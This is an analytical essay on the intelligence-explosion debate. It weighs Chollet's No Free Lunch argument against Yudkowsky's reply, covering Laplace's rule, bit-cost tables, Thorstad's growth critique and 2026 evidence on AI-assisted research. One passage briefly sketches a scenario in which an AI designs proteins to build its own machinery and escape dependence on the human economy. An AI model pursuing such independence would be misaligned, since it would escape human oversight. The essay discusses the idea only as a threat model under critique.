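1. No problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems.
2. If intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, it therefore exists only relative to a specific problem, and there is no general intelligence.
3. Every intelligent system is accordingly specialised: a Go program in Go, an octopus in being an octopus, a human in being human.
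4. A specialised mind depends on its body, environment and upbringing, so improving the brain alone gains little.
5. No single AI will therefore set off runaway improvement. Civilisation as a whole improves intelligence, at a roughly linear pace.

Step 1 restates the NFL theorem in plain language, if it refers to a uniform average. The theorem also supports a weaker version of step 2, that no algorithm beats chance on every problem. But Chollet makes a stronger claim, about "a specific problem", and the theorem does not rule out a machine that is good at everything people want done, including AI design. Yudkowsky makes the same objection at length. The mathematical part of the argument therefore fails before Chollet discusses self-improving machines.

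Chollet argues from observation that all intelligent systems are specialised. His artificial examples, programs that play Go or sort images into 10,000 categories, fairly represented AI in 2017. His biological examples are less helpful. Humans have learned to do calculus, play chess and fly aircraft, so calling them "specialised in being human" sets no limit until someone specifies what that excludes. Yudkowsky replies that people can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't, and that anyone who dislikes calling this a gap in intelligence can call it something else.

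Chollet's conclusion wouldn't follow even if every intelligence were specialised. Good's feedback loop uses only one intellectual activity, the design of machines. A system that could design AI and do nothing else would be as specialised as a Go program, and it could still start the loop. To rule that out, Chollet needs the claim that improving a mind without also improving its surroundings gains little. He supports that claim with examples and with arguments about how science and economies grow.

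### Octopus bodies, feral children and high IQs

Chollet asks what would happen to a newly created human brain placed in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea. He doubts that the brain would learn to use the eight limbs or survive more than a few days, because the human brain has built-in expectations of hands that can grasp, a mouth that can suck and eyes on a moving head.

Yudkowsky considers it an open empirical question whether the part of the brain that controls movement can learn to control a different body. It may be unable to, like a predictor that gives a coin a 73 percent chance of heads no matter how earlier flips landed. Or it may start with a strong expectation that experience can change, like a predictor that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. Either way, he adds, people could probably learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot from a console, just as they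 learn to fly aircraft.

His coin example shows how much evidence it can take to correct an inherited expectation. If the coin really lands heads 7 percent of the time, a predictor that pools its 98 imaginary flips with the real ones still estimates the chance of heads at about 13 percent after a thousand flips, and it needs more than six thousand to get below 8 percent. Yudkowsky accepts that any learner needs some experience of a new problem, but he objects that Chollet gives no reason to think it needs a lot, and that an AI which takes three days to learn an octopus body is hardly held back. This is a fair answer to a claim of impossibility, but it leaves open how much experience a machine would need to get better at designing AI.

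Chollet cites feral children as evidence that human intelligence comes from culture as well as from the brain. He admits the evidence is scarce but reports that children who grow up without human company never acquire language afterwards. Yudkowsky compares this with vision. A child's visual cortex doesn't develop properly without light, yet the knowledge of how to see isn't stored in the light. Light was reliably present during evolution, so genes came to depend on it, and they may have come to depend on other people in the same way. Feral children therefore show what human brains need, which may differ from what a machine needs.

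Yudkowsky's positive evidence comes from Go. Human players learn from stronger players and from a huge stock of recorded games. DeepMind's program AlphaGo also started from recorded human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero used none and far surpassed human players after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky sees no reason why a machine couldn't learn to reason or do science in a similar way, since humanity also had to teach itself. One possible reason is that a computer can play a whole game of Go in moments and fixed rules determine who has won, whereas a program that teaches itself science has to get its results from the world, where experiments take time and money. No theorem forbids a machine from teaching itself science, but success at Go is weak evidence that it would do so quickly.

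Chollet also argues from people with very high IQs. If the brain were the limit on problem solving, he reasons, these people would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable and take over the world. He accepts that IQ predicts success up to a point, but finds no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is likely to achieve more than someone with 130. The physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126, and James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, reported 124. Roughly 50,000 living people have an IQ of 170 or higher, and Chollet asks how many of them will solve a problem even a tenth as significant as Watson's. Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018) reproduces the passage.

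The two famous scientists are weak evidence, because scores in the 120s and 130s are much more common than scores of 170 or above. On the usual scale, about nine percent of people score above 120, and there are more than ten thousand people between 120 and 140 for every person at 170 or above. Even if people in the higher group were a thousand times as likely to make a great discovery, the lower group would still produce more than ten times as many people who made one.

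Yudkowsky objects to the comparison because all human brains share nearly the same design. Sexual reproduction keeps them similar by breaking up any new mechanism that needs many genes at once. If a mechanism has ten parts and half the population carries each part, only about one person in a thousand has all ten. Even the mathematician John von Neumann had a brain of ordinary size and speed, so he is a poor guide to what a machine with a different design could do. Yudkowsky usually tests such arguments by applying them to chimpanzees. The cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but it would be a mistake to infer that humans can't reach the Moon.

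The chimpanzee comparison shows that we can't infer the limits of all minds from the limits of one kind of brain. It is much weaker evidence that a better brain is enough, because humans also differ from chimpanzees in culture. People had roughly their present brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a rocket. Chollet himself describes a gifted person born 10,000 years ago, with a small vocabulary, no writing and few intellectual challenges. A better brain was probably necessary for reaching the Moon, but the dispute about an intelligence explosion is largely about how long such advances take.

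### Intelligence stored in civilisation

Chollet concludes more broadly that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, mathematics, computers and science. As evidence, he notes that billions of human brains have existed and none has designed an intelligence greater than its own. He infers that no single person can do so in a lifetime. Civilisation may eventually create superhuman AI, but he thinks such an AI will be no more able than people are to create something greater than itself.

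The count of billions of people is poor evidence, because hardly any of them had a computer. In 1900 the same argument would have implied that nobody would ever fly an aeroplane. Chollet's comparison between one person and one AI is also misleading. Anyone with enough hardware can run a million copies of a program, and a million copies working on AI design are more like a research community than an individual. Yudkowsky remarks that counting such a system as a hundred agents or as one makes little practical difference if it pursues its goals coherently.

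Yudkowsky then states the premise he thinks Chollet needs, that no single agent can do much better on any problem than civilisation has done by working hard on it. He calls this obviously false, since AlphaGo Zero and the chess computer Deep Blue both did better. He also cites a game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated online with the help of four chess masters. Yudkowsky thinks people combine their brainpower very inefficiently, and that a machine wouldn't need the processing power of a thousand brains to outdo a thousand people.

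These examples don't separate the individual from civilisation as cleanly as he suggests. Kasparov had studied the games of earlier generations, and large companies built Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero with the products of a worldwide chip industry. A single system can clearly overtake civilisation at a well-defined task once civilisation has built it. But success at chess or Go is no evidence about whether such a system could then build its own successor without much further help.

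Stored knowledge might help a machine more than it helps people. Chollet argues that scientific progress is slowed partly because training takes longer and each scientist's field gets narrower. Yudkowsky answers that every human has to start learning from scratch, whereas what a machine has learned can be copied. But access to knowledge does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that humanity already has everything in the Library of Congress, and that this knowledge has helped it only to a limited extent.

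### Bottlenecks

A stronger argument is that improving one part of a system typically turns another part into the bottleneck. In the essay, Chollet compares a better brain to a faster conveyor belt, which can't raise a factory's output by itself. In a podcast clip, *François Chollet: Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he agrees that recursive self-improvement is real and that any problem-solving process can be accelerated, but says these bottlenecks prevent an explosion. This argument doesn't depend on the NFL theorem or the claim that all intelligence is specialised.

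Computer scientists call the underlying arithmetic Amdahl's law. Suppose that a share $p$ of a project's time goes on work that becomes $s$ times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The project as a whole then becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If $p$ is nine-tenths, the factor stays below 10 however large $s$ becomes.

Chollet claims that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design. Yudkowsky tests this by imagining AI researchers who think a thousand times as fast and have computers, but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that their progress might be only 50 times as fast, which would still be a huge change. But he thinks that giving today's researchers processors a thousand times as fast would make progress at most 5 times as fast.

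The thought experiment is a good reply to the claim that brains don't matter, because even doubling the pace of research would refute it. The figure of 50 has much less support. According to the formula, thinking would have to take up 98 percent of the time in AI research, with waiting on computers and everything else taking up the rest. If thinking took up half the time, making it a thousand times faster would not quite double the pace. Researchers could adapt by choosing smaller experiments, as Yudkowsky expects, but he has no measurement of how much this would help.

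Yudkowsky also answers more generally that intelligent agents work around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy kept growing and didn't run out of wheat in 1200. That is true over centuries, but an explosion would require an AI to remove one bottleneck after another very quickly, including slow physical ones such as building power stations and chip factories. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI able to design proteins at will could build its own machinery and stop depending on the human economy. Such an AI would already far exceed human abilities, so the example can't show that an AI could overcome the bottlenecks it would face before reaching that level.

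### Linear progress and the world economy

Chollet observes that self-improving systems are common. Robots help make better robots, empires use their conquests to conquer more, and investors reinvest their gains. He claims that bottlenecks and counter-reactions limit all such systems to linear or S-shaped growth, and that no complex real-world system keeps growing exponentially. His main example is science, which he considers perhaps the closest observable thing to a self-improving AI. He judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics isn't advancing much faster than in 1920, although far more people now work in both fields.

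Yudkowsky replies that world GDP is an obvious counterexample to the general claim. He is right, because an economy that grows by a few percent every year is growing roughly exponentially. But that growth is too slow to be a model for an intelligence explosion. Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing at 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. World GDP has also grown partly because the population has grown, so it isn't a pure case of a system improving itself.

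Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet about the recent history of science. He blames it mainly on human bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to hold back a single unified agent, and he allows that physics may be running out of discoveries. This is the weakest part of his reply, because he gives no evidence about bureaucracy and defers the subject to a much longer discussion. If physics is running out of discoveries, machines will face the same shortage.

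Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, partly agrees with Chollet in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepts that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals changed history, and mentions the sad story of the prodigy William James Sidis. But he thinks science has been accelerating, because people use scientific progress to make more of it. For example, quantum physics helps engineers build computers, and physicists use computers to run simulations. He adds that a large and fast enough simulated population of average humans would speed up discovery, though he expects better tools to matter more. So one can accept Chollet's view that intelligence depends heavily on tools and culture and still expect progress to accelerate.

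Chollet and Barak disagree about the pace of science but share no unit for measuring it, and the choice of unit can determine whether progress looks linear or exponential. In chess, for example, a lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1 for the stronger player, and a lead of 800 points to about 100 to 1. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

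A better question is how strongly the level of a technology affects the speed of further improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard economic model of innovation. In its simplest form, with a fixed number of researchers, the level of technology $A$ follows

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\varepsilon}$$

where $c$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when $A$ rises by one percent. If $\varepsilon$ is 0, growth is linear. If it is between 0 and 1, improvement gets faster but the percentage growth rate falls. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. If $\varepsilon$ stayed above 1 forever, $A$ would become infinite in a finite time.

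On this model, Chollet is right that feedback doesn't guarantee exponential growth, and Good was wrong to write that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But linear growth is only the special case in which the help from earlier discoveries exactly offsets the growing difficulty of new ones. Bottlenecks can make $\varepsilon$ fall as growth continues, so growth may accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating.

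### Thorstad's case without the theorem

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes only the assumptions about growth, rejecting the hypothesis that self-improving machines will sustain exponential or faster growth until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

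Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, particularly because rapid growth often doesn't last. A famous 1960 extrapolation showed the world's population becoming infinite by 2026, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. He also expects physical limits to slow self-improvement. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

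Thorstad thinks that ideas for improving AI will become harder to find, and he compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with machines can't avoid this trend, because the problems themselves get harder.

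His semiconductor figures also show why falling productivity doesn't settle whether AI can sustain its own improvement. Chip capacity doubled about every two years, growing by a factor of about three million over those 43 years, while research effort grew about eighteenfold. Capacity therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. If every doubling of capacity had added 15 percent to research effort, growth would have sustained itself without any more people or money. Chips don't do research, so this is only an illustration, but whether AI can sustain its own improvement depends on how fast it adds research effort as well as on how fast the problems get harder.

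The same figures weaken one of Thorstad's replies to Bostrom. Bostrom calculates the rate at which an AI improves by dividing the design effort applied to it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Thorstad cites the eighteenfold rise in effort as evidence that the recalcitrance of hardware has increased. The effort needed for each doubling did increase, but the effort needed for each additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Thorstad's conclusion about intelligence therefore depends on a separate argument that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

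For this he cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. He also notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose by a factor of 33 million in fifty years, and few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent as they were. This is a good reason not to predict intelligence directly from hardware. The chess and Go results are in Elo points, however, so they look linear partly because of the scale. An explosion depends on how much better the machines become at AI research, which none of these measures tests.

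Thorstad is most convincing when he examines the arguments for an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers had defended the premise that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing had only a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, and that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems. The second objection is similar to Chollet's point about IQ and achievement.

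Thorstad's reasons for doubt are stronger the longer the growth has to last. They count for much less against a short burst in which AI speeds up its own development for a few years, and he grants that research often accelerates early on.

### The evidence in late 2026

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how strong the feedback is in AI research. They measured AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculated that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic had reported a fourfold productivity gain from its model Claude after a rise of 16 points, which is about 9 percent a point and probably an overestimate. The feedback therefore looked too weak to sustain acceleration, though it was strengthening. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the researchers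 call the calibration "very loose" and don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

METR published newer evidence in November 2026, after eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier on easily measured tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI help with research. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful (Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). METR concluded that extra computing power doesn't explain the speed-up, though *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports that some sceptics think spending on computing power is driving the gains.

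If METR is right, human brains were a significant bottleneck in AI design after all, and machines have begun to ease it. That does not amount to self-sustaining acceleration, which would require the pace of progress to keep rising even with computing power and the number of researchers fixed. The companies have not published enough about their research spending for outsiders to tell whether the pace would keep rising under those conditions.

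## Yudkowsky's reply on the theorem, 2017

Chollet mentions the NFL theorem only briefly, and his arguments about bottlenecks and growth don't depend on it. Two of his critics singled it out anyway. One of them, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, described the theorem in *Quickies*, a blog post from early December 2017, as the trivial statement that nobody can outperform brute-force search on random instances of an optimization problem. He wrote that citing it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI "is not a promising sign".

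This remark depends on the word "random", and Aaronson didn't show that the problems people want AI to solve aren't random instances. He said more about the rest of the essay, where he found some valuable critiques but nothing close to a proof of impossibility, for which computer science has a strict standard. He thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as the near-certainty of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting that machines will soon surpass people. Aaronson said he didn't know how much of human ability machines would match with a few more orders of magnitude of computing power. So one can think the theorem is irrelevant without expecting an intelligence explosion.

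Yudkowsky, the other critic, supplied the argument that Aaronson left out.

### When a general limit binds in a particular world

Yudkowsky had already set out the idea in *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, a page on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety. The page is undated, but LessWrong's *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* dates the site's best writing to around 2015 to 2017, and his reply to Chollet cites the page as earlier discussion.

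Yudkowsky uses "No Free Lunch" loosely in his reply, to mean any proof that some problem has no general solution. He suggests that such proofs amount to the claim that for every universe where an action gains you $5, there is another where the same action loses you $5. He answers that we live in only one of these universes, and that it is "low-entropy", meaning far more ordered and predictable than one with its atoms placed at random. In an orderly universe, an action that has gained you $5 many times will probably do so again.

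His other examples come from the theory of computation. No program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Programmers avoid this problem by choosing programs that do stop, or by considering only those that finish within a quadrillion steps. Predicting a protein's lowest-energy shape is, in theory, roughly as hard as a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. There is no known physical shortcut either, so some proteins never reach that shape, and living things use the ones that fold reliably. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later predicted the shapes of many natural proteins accurately, although the general problem is still just as hard.

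Yudkowsky's title includes the word "often", and he gives an example of a limit that does apply. He counts the second law of thermodynamics as another result of this type, and that law really does rule out perpetual motion machines in our universe.

This concession shows that "our universe is a special case" isn't a sufficient reply. Physicists usually explain the second law by counting, much as mathematicians prove the NFL theorems. Evenly mixed arrangements of a gas's molecules vastly outnumber all others, so a gas left alone mixes and stays mixed. The count is a good guide to real gases because their molecules move almost as if at random. The NFL count would be an equally good guide to real problems if their solutions were distributed almost as if at random, as they are when the problem is to guess a random password. Anyone who dismisses the theorem therefore has to say how the world is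 special and show that a learner can use that difference.

### Two ways of knowing nothing about a coin

In the reply that MIRI published on 6 December 2017, Yudkowsky works through the simplest case he can find, a program that predicts the flips of a coin that may be biased. It uses Laplace's rule of succession, a formula from the early days of probability theory. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, the rule gives

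$$P(\text{next flip is heads}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Before any flips, the probability of heads is 1/2. After four heads and no tails, the probability of tails is 1/6, and the rule never assigns zero probability to an unseen result. After 150 heads and 75 tails, the probability of heads is about 2/3.

Laplace's rule follows from Bayesian updating on the flips if the coin has a fixed frequency of heads and every frequency between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. The uniform average in the NFL theorem corresponds to a different prior, under which every sequence of flips is equally likely. Both priors sound like complete ignorance, but they lead to very different predictions. Under the NFL prior, a thousand heads followed by a tail is exactly as likely as a thousand heads followed by another head, so the probability of a tail after a thousand heads is still 1 in 2. Under Laplace's rule,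 it has fallen to 1 in 1,002.

So someone who accepts the uniform average as a description of the world can't even learn that a coin is biased. Yudkowsky points out that someone using Laplace's rule can, without any specific knowledge of the coin. The rule works whether the coin favours heads or tails, and if the coin is fair, the rule's predictions soon settle near 50-50.

Specific knowledge helps surprisingly little. If a coin lands heads 73 percent of the time, a predictor with that figure built in has the right probability from the first flip. Yudkowsky expects the estimate from Laplace's rule to be around 3/4 within a dozen flips and around 73 percent after a couple of hundred. He is a little optimistic about the first dozen, after which the estimate is typically off by about 11 percentage points. After 200 flips, the typical error is about 3 points.

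### What generality costs in bits

Yudkowsky says that Laplace's rule does "not do much worse" than 50-50 on a fair coin, but he doesn't calculate how much worse. A standard measure is the number of bits needed to record the flips using the predictor's probabilities. Recording a result that the predictor gave probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. A result with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three, so good predictions make the record shorter.

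For Laplace's rule, the total depends only on how many heads there are. For example, the probability of heads, heads, tails is $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{12}$, and it is the same for the other two orders. In general, a sequence of $n$ flips with $k$ heads takes

$$\log_2(n+1) + \log_2\binom{n}{k}$$

bits. The first term is the cost of stating the number of heads, which can be anything from 0 to $n$. The second is the cost of stating which of the arrangements with that many heads occurred. For 73 heads in 100 flips the two terms are about 6.7 and 80.7 bits, or 87.3 in all before rounding.

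| Result of 100 flips | Always 50-50 | Always 73 percent heads | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 heads | 100 | 84.1 | 87.3 |
| 7 heads | 100 | 178.9 | 40.6 |
| 50 heads | 100 | 117.2 | 103.0 |
| Average over all sequences | 100 | 117.2 | 102.3 |

Knowing the coin's bias in advance saves only 3.2 bits over learning it from the flips with Laplace's rule when 73 flips come up heads. If only 7 do, the same built-in assumption predicts very badly, while Laplace's rule adapts.

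The last row is the patternless world of the NFL theorem, where the general rule loses an average of 2.3 bits over 100 flips. Its loss grows very slowly, reaching only about 9 bits over a million flips, because its predictions settle near 50-50. The rule with the fixed bias keeps losing at the same rate and ends up about 170,000 bits behind. It is the narrowest predictor Yudkowsky discusses and loses the most, which contradicts his statement that none of them need do very much worse than 50-50 in such a world.

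Laplace's rule beats the 50-50 rule only when at least 61 of the 100 flips show the same face, which happens in about one sequence in 28. It gains the most, more than 93 bits, when all the flips are the same, and it never loses more than about 3 bits. Wolpert and Macready had described how one search algorithm could similarly beat another by a lot on a few problems and lose to it by a tiny amount on many.

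The losses and gains don't quite cancel, although the theorem might lead one to expect that they would. Predictors tie exactly when they are scored by the number of right and wrong guesses instead. On that score every predictor, even Solomonoff induction, averages 50 errors in 100 flips. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* points out that Solomonoff induction does worse than chance forever on some sequences, since it does better than chance on others and the average has to come out even.

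When the score is the number of bits, the 50-50 rule has a better average than any other rule. For a single coin flip, a predictor that gives heads a probability of 3/4 needs about 0.4 bits if the coin lands heads and 2 bits if it lands tails, an average of about 1.2, while the 50-50 rule always needs exactly one. Any other odds lose more when they are wrong than they gain when they are right. Bits are therefore a harsher test of the general learner than the theorem's own score, but the learner still loses very little.

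A designer can reduce the loss further by mixing predictors. If a program gives half its weight to the 50-50 rule and half to Laplace's rule, the probability it assigns to any sequence is at least half of what either rule would assign, so it never needs more than one bit beyond what the better rule needs. Solomonoff induction works the same way but gives weight to every computable rule, including the very simple 50-50 rule. This is why Yudkowsky can say that it would do only slightly worse than 50-50 even in a universe that avoided patterns.

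### From a fixed bias to Solomonoff induction

Laplace's rule is far from the most general predictor. If a coin alternates between heads and tails for 100 flips, the rule needs 103 bits to encode the sequence because it uses only the counts of heads and tails. Recording the flips directly would take 100. A slightly more general program could apply the rule separately to the flips that follow a head and those that follow a tail. It would need about 12 bits for the alternating sequence and an average of a little under 104 for flips with no pattern. But it would still miss part of the pattern in a sequence that repeats heads, tails, tails, which a person recognises after a few rounds.

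Yudkowsky uses such comparisons to rank predictors by how wide a range of realistic environments they do well in:

1. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is ideal for one kind of coin.
2. Laplace's rule does almost as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it also handles coins with any other fixed bias.
3. A human can also spot simple patterns in time.
4. A machine running Solomonoff induction, if anyone could build one, would do well in any environment whose program is substantially shorter than the data it has seen.

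Yudkowsky accepts Chollet's claim that one can understand intelligence only with respect to a specific problem, but replies that some problems are more general than others. Finding the simple computation behind a sequence is a more general problem than finding the frequency of heads, because such a computation might involve a frequency, among other things. Human intelligence may also be specific to a class of problems, but that class can be very broad. People can function on the Moon because it has enough in common with the Earth, and an electron's charge there is the same as it was yesterday. Yudkowsky says a human would stop functioning in a universe where the next electron's charge had nothing to do with the last one's.

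Yudkowsky acknowledges that the ranking depends on which environments count as realistic. Under a uniform average, no class of problems is more general than another of the same size. He also calls the ordering informal and claims it only for "large enough milestones". That caution is sensible, because many pairs of predictors have no clear order. A person watching a coin without pencil and paper would estimate its bias less accurately than Laplace's rule does, and people expect tails after a run of heads. Humans rank above the rule mainly because they can learn and use it.

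AlphaGo Zero is even harder to rank by generality. Yudkowsky writes that Laplace's rule, AlphaGo Zero, a human and a Solomonoff inductor "just learn successively more general problem classes". But AlphaGo Zero can't predict a biased coin and Laplace's rule can't play Go, so neither covers the other's problems. The learning method behind AlphaGo Zero is arguably more general than the program itself. The day before Yudkowsky's reply appeared, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which used a similar method to reach superhuman strength in chess and shogi as well as Go, though it had to train for each game separately.

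Yudkowsky uses AlphaGo Zero mainly to show that a learner can surpass all the knowledge people have accumulated on a subject. He argues that even the most talented person could not reinvent the art of Go alone and then beat a professional of the lowest rank. AlphaGo Zero did much more than that, with a simpler design than its predecessor and no hand-made features indicating what matters on the board.

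This is strong evidence against the idea that accumulated human knowledge limits what a single system can achieve, but weak evidence about generality, because the designers gave the program the exact rules of one game. When Yudkowsky extends the case to reasoning and science, he grants that someone could perhaps argue otherwise, but says he knows of no computer science theorem that settles the question. That is a fair reply to Chollet, who had said that we know "for a fact" from the theorem that general intelligence doesn't exist.

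### Does the argument rule out humans?

The Arbital page ends with a shorter objection, that human intelligence works in the real world, so no NFL theorem can forbid an intelligence that works at least that well. Any argument that such a theorem prohibits machine intelligence in general proves too much, because it would also rule out intelligence in the human brain, which is a physical system. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky compares this objection with the usual answer to people who think Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes AGI impossible, which is to ask why their argument doesn't rule out humans.

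The objection works against anyone who takes the theorem to forbid thinking machines. Chollet doesn't go that far, since he expects civilisation to produce superhuman AI eventually. He also regards humans as specialised, and if they are, their existence is no counterexample to the claim that general intelligence is impossible.

This answer makes the premise defensible, but the premise then no longer supports the conclusion. A machine could outperform every human at every kind of work, including AI research, and still count as specialised in Chollet's sense.

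Chollet could avoid this by using "general" more narrowly, to mean able to handle about as wide a range of tasks as a human can. If machines couldn't be general in this sense, that would be a real obstacle to an intelligence explosion. But humans are general in this sense by definition, so the theorem can't show that such intelligence is impossible. Chollet has to use the wide meaning to apply the theorem and the narrow one to draw his conclusion about what machines can do.

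However, the existence of humans doesn't show that machines could be much more capable than humans. Yudkowsky therefore asks why Chollet's argument doesn't also rule out humans far outperforming chimpanzees. A chimpanzee, a physicist and a tossed coin make equally good guesses when averaged over all possible problems. That equality is compatible with the enormous difference between chimpanzees and physicists on problems that matter, so it is also compatible with a similar difference between physicists and machines.

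A later online explainer, *what are the no free lunch theorems*, repeats the argument more confidently. It notes that the theorems haven't prevented humans from exploiting the universe's structure for research and development, and concludes that they won't prevent artificial systems from doing so "much more effectively". This is correct about the theorems, but it gives no reason to expect artificial systems to be much more effective. That depends on how much exploitable structure people have missed and how hard it is to find.

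Yudkowsky also asks the chimpanzee question about Chollet's other arguments, but it is a weaker reply to them. Chollet suggests, for instance, that a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them. Yudkowsky asks why this doesn't prove that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees. It doesn't prove that, but a problem that grows with the size of a system can be manageable until the system gets too large. Elephants are much larger than mice, yet an animal ten times as tall as an elephant would collapse under its own weight. The comparison with chimpanzees fully answers the argument from the theorem, because the theorem applies equally at every level of ability, but coordination problems could still become serious somewhere above the human level.

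### What the ordering leaves open about speed

Yudkowsky grants that intelligence has limits. The smartest possible mind can't expand faster than light, and its growth must end when it runs out of atoms and usable energy. He denies that being bounded makes it harmless, and gives the example of a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but would still kill anyone in a heat-resistant suit. However, even if no theorem forbids a more general predictor, it doesn't follow that anyone can build one quickly.

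The ordering of predictors puts a human above Laplace's rule and Solomonoff induction above a human, but it doesn't measure the distance between them or the work needed to get from one to the next. Nobody can build the top-ranked predictor, Solomonoff induction. Legg's result about prediction suggests that moving up the ordering requires more complexity, since a computable predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex.

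The coin example also ignores computing time. Laplace's rule takes two additions and a division for each flip. A program that searches for the computation behind a sequence by trying every 40-bit candidate must test about a trillion, and ten more bits multiply that number by about a thousand. A more general learner may therefore need very few observations and still be too slow to be useful. Clever methods avoid most of this search on particular kinds of problem, and much AI research goes into finding them.

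More importantly, being a better predictor is different from being able to design one. Laplace's rule can be applied to a billion alternating flips without turning into a rule that recognises alternation; a programmer has to make that change. AlphaGo Zero improved its play enormously but didn't redesign its own learning method, which remained the work of DeepMind's researchers. Yudkowsky acknowledges the difference. He notes that Go programs had recently improved very fast without anything he would consider a seed AI, and says that by 2017 he preferred the broader question of how the power of a thinking system grows with more resources and further optimization. Self-improvement is only one part of that question. But Go, his best example of rapid progress, is therefore not an example of the feedback loop that Chollet was disputing.

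Yudkowsky refers readers to his earlier essay *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* for evidence about the loop itself, which it draws from the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection enlarges brains only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. From the growth of our ancestors' brains over the last few million years, he infers that each addition to brain size was bringing a larger benefit than before, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving too. Chollet could attribute part of that increasing benefit to culture, since language and tools may have made larger brains more useful. A machine that starts with all of human culture would not necessarily get that boost again.

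## The dispute over assuming an orderly world, 2019–2026

Yudkowsky's reply to the theorem depends on the factual claim that we live in an orderly world. The usual evidence for it is that regularities found in the past have generally lasted. The Scottish philosopher David Hume explained in 1748 why this evidence can't settle the matter. The fact that regularities have lasted so far is a reason to expect them to continue only if the future will resemble the past, which is what the evidence was supposed to show. Philosophers call this circularity the problem of induction, where induction means inference from observed cases to unobserved ones.

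Wolpert restates the problem with two professors who design search algorithms. Professor Smith's algorithms have beaten Professor Jones's on most problems so far, so most observers would expect Smith to keep winning. A contrarian expects Jones to start winning. Both forecasts are rules for predicting new cases from old ones, so the NFL theorem for learning applies to them too. The contrarian's forecast is more accurate than the other observers' in as many possible universes as it is less accurate, even if Jones always searches at random.

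Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare the NFL theorems with Hume's two-part argument about induction. The first part is that logic alone can't show that induction will work, because a world where it fails involves no contradiction. The second is that experience can't show it either without circularity. The theorems are a precise version of only the first part. To conclude from them that no learning algorithm has any justification, one also needs the second part, which is two and a half centuries older than the theorems and applies to all of science.

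### As many priors on each side

Wolpert accepts that the real world favours some algorithms, but repeats his earlier point that knowing "the world isn't uniform" isn't enough to work out which one to use. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), he says that, loosely speaking, there are "as many priors" for which algorithm A predicts better than algorithm B as there are for which B predicts better than A.

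The proof averages over all possible priors on the eight functions of three inputs. The functions are interchangeable, so each has an average probability of 1/8. An algorithm's expected score under a prior is the sum of its scores on the functions, weighted by their probabilities, so averaging the expected score over all priors gives the same result as averaging the scores uniformly over the functions.

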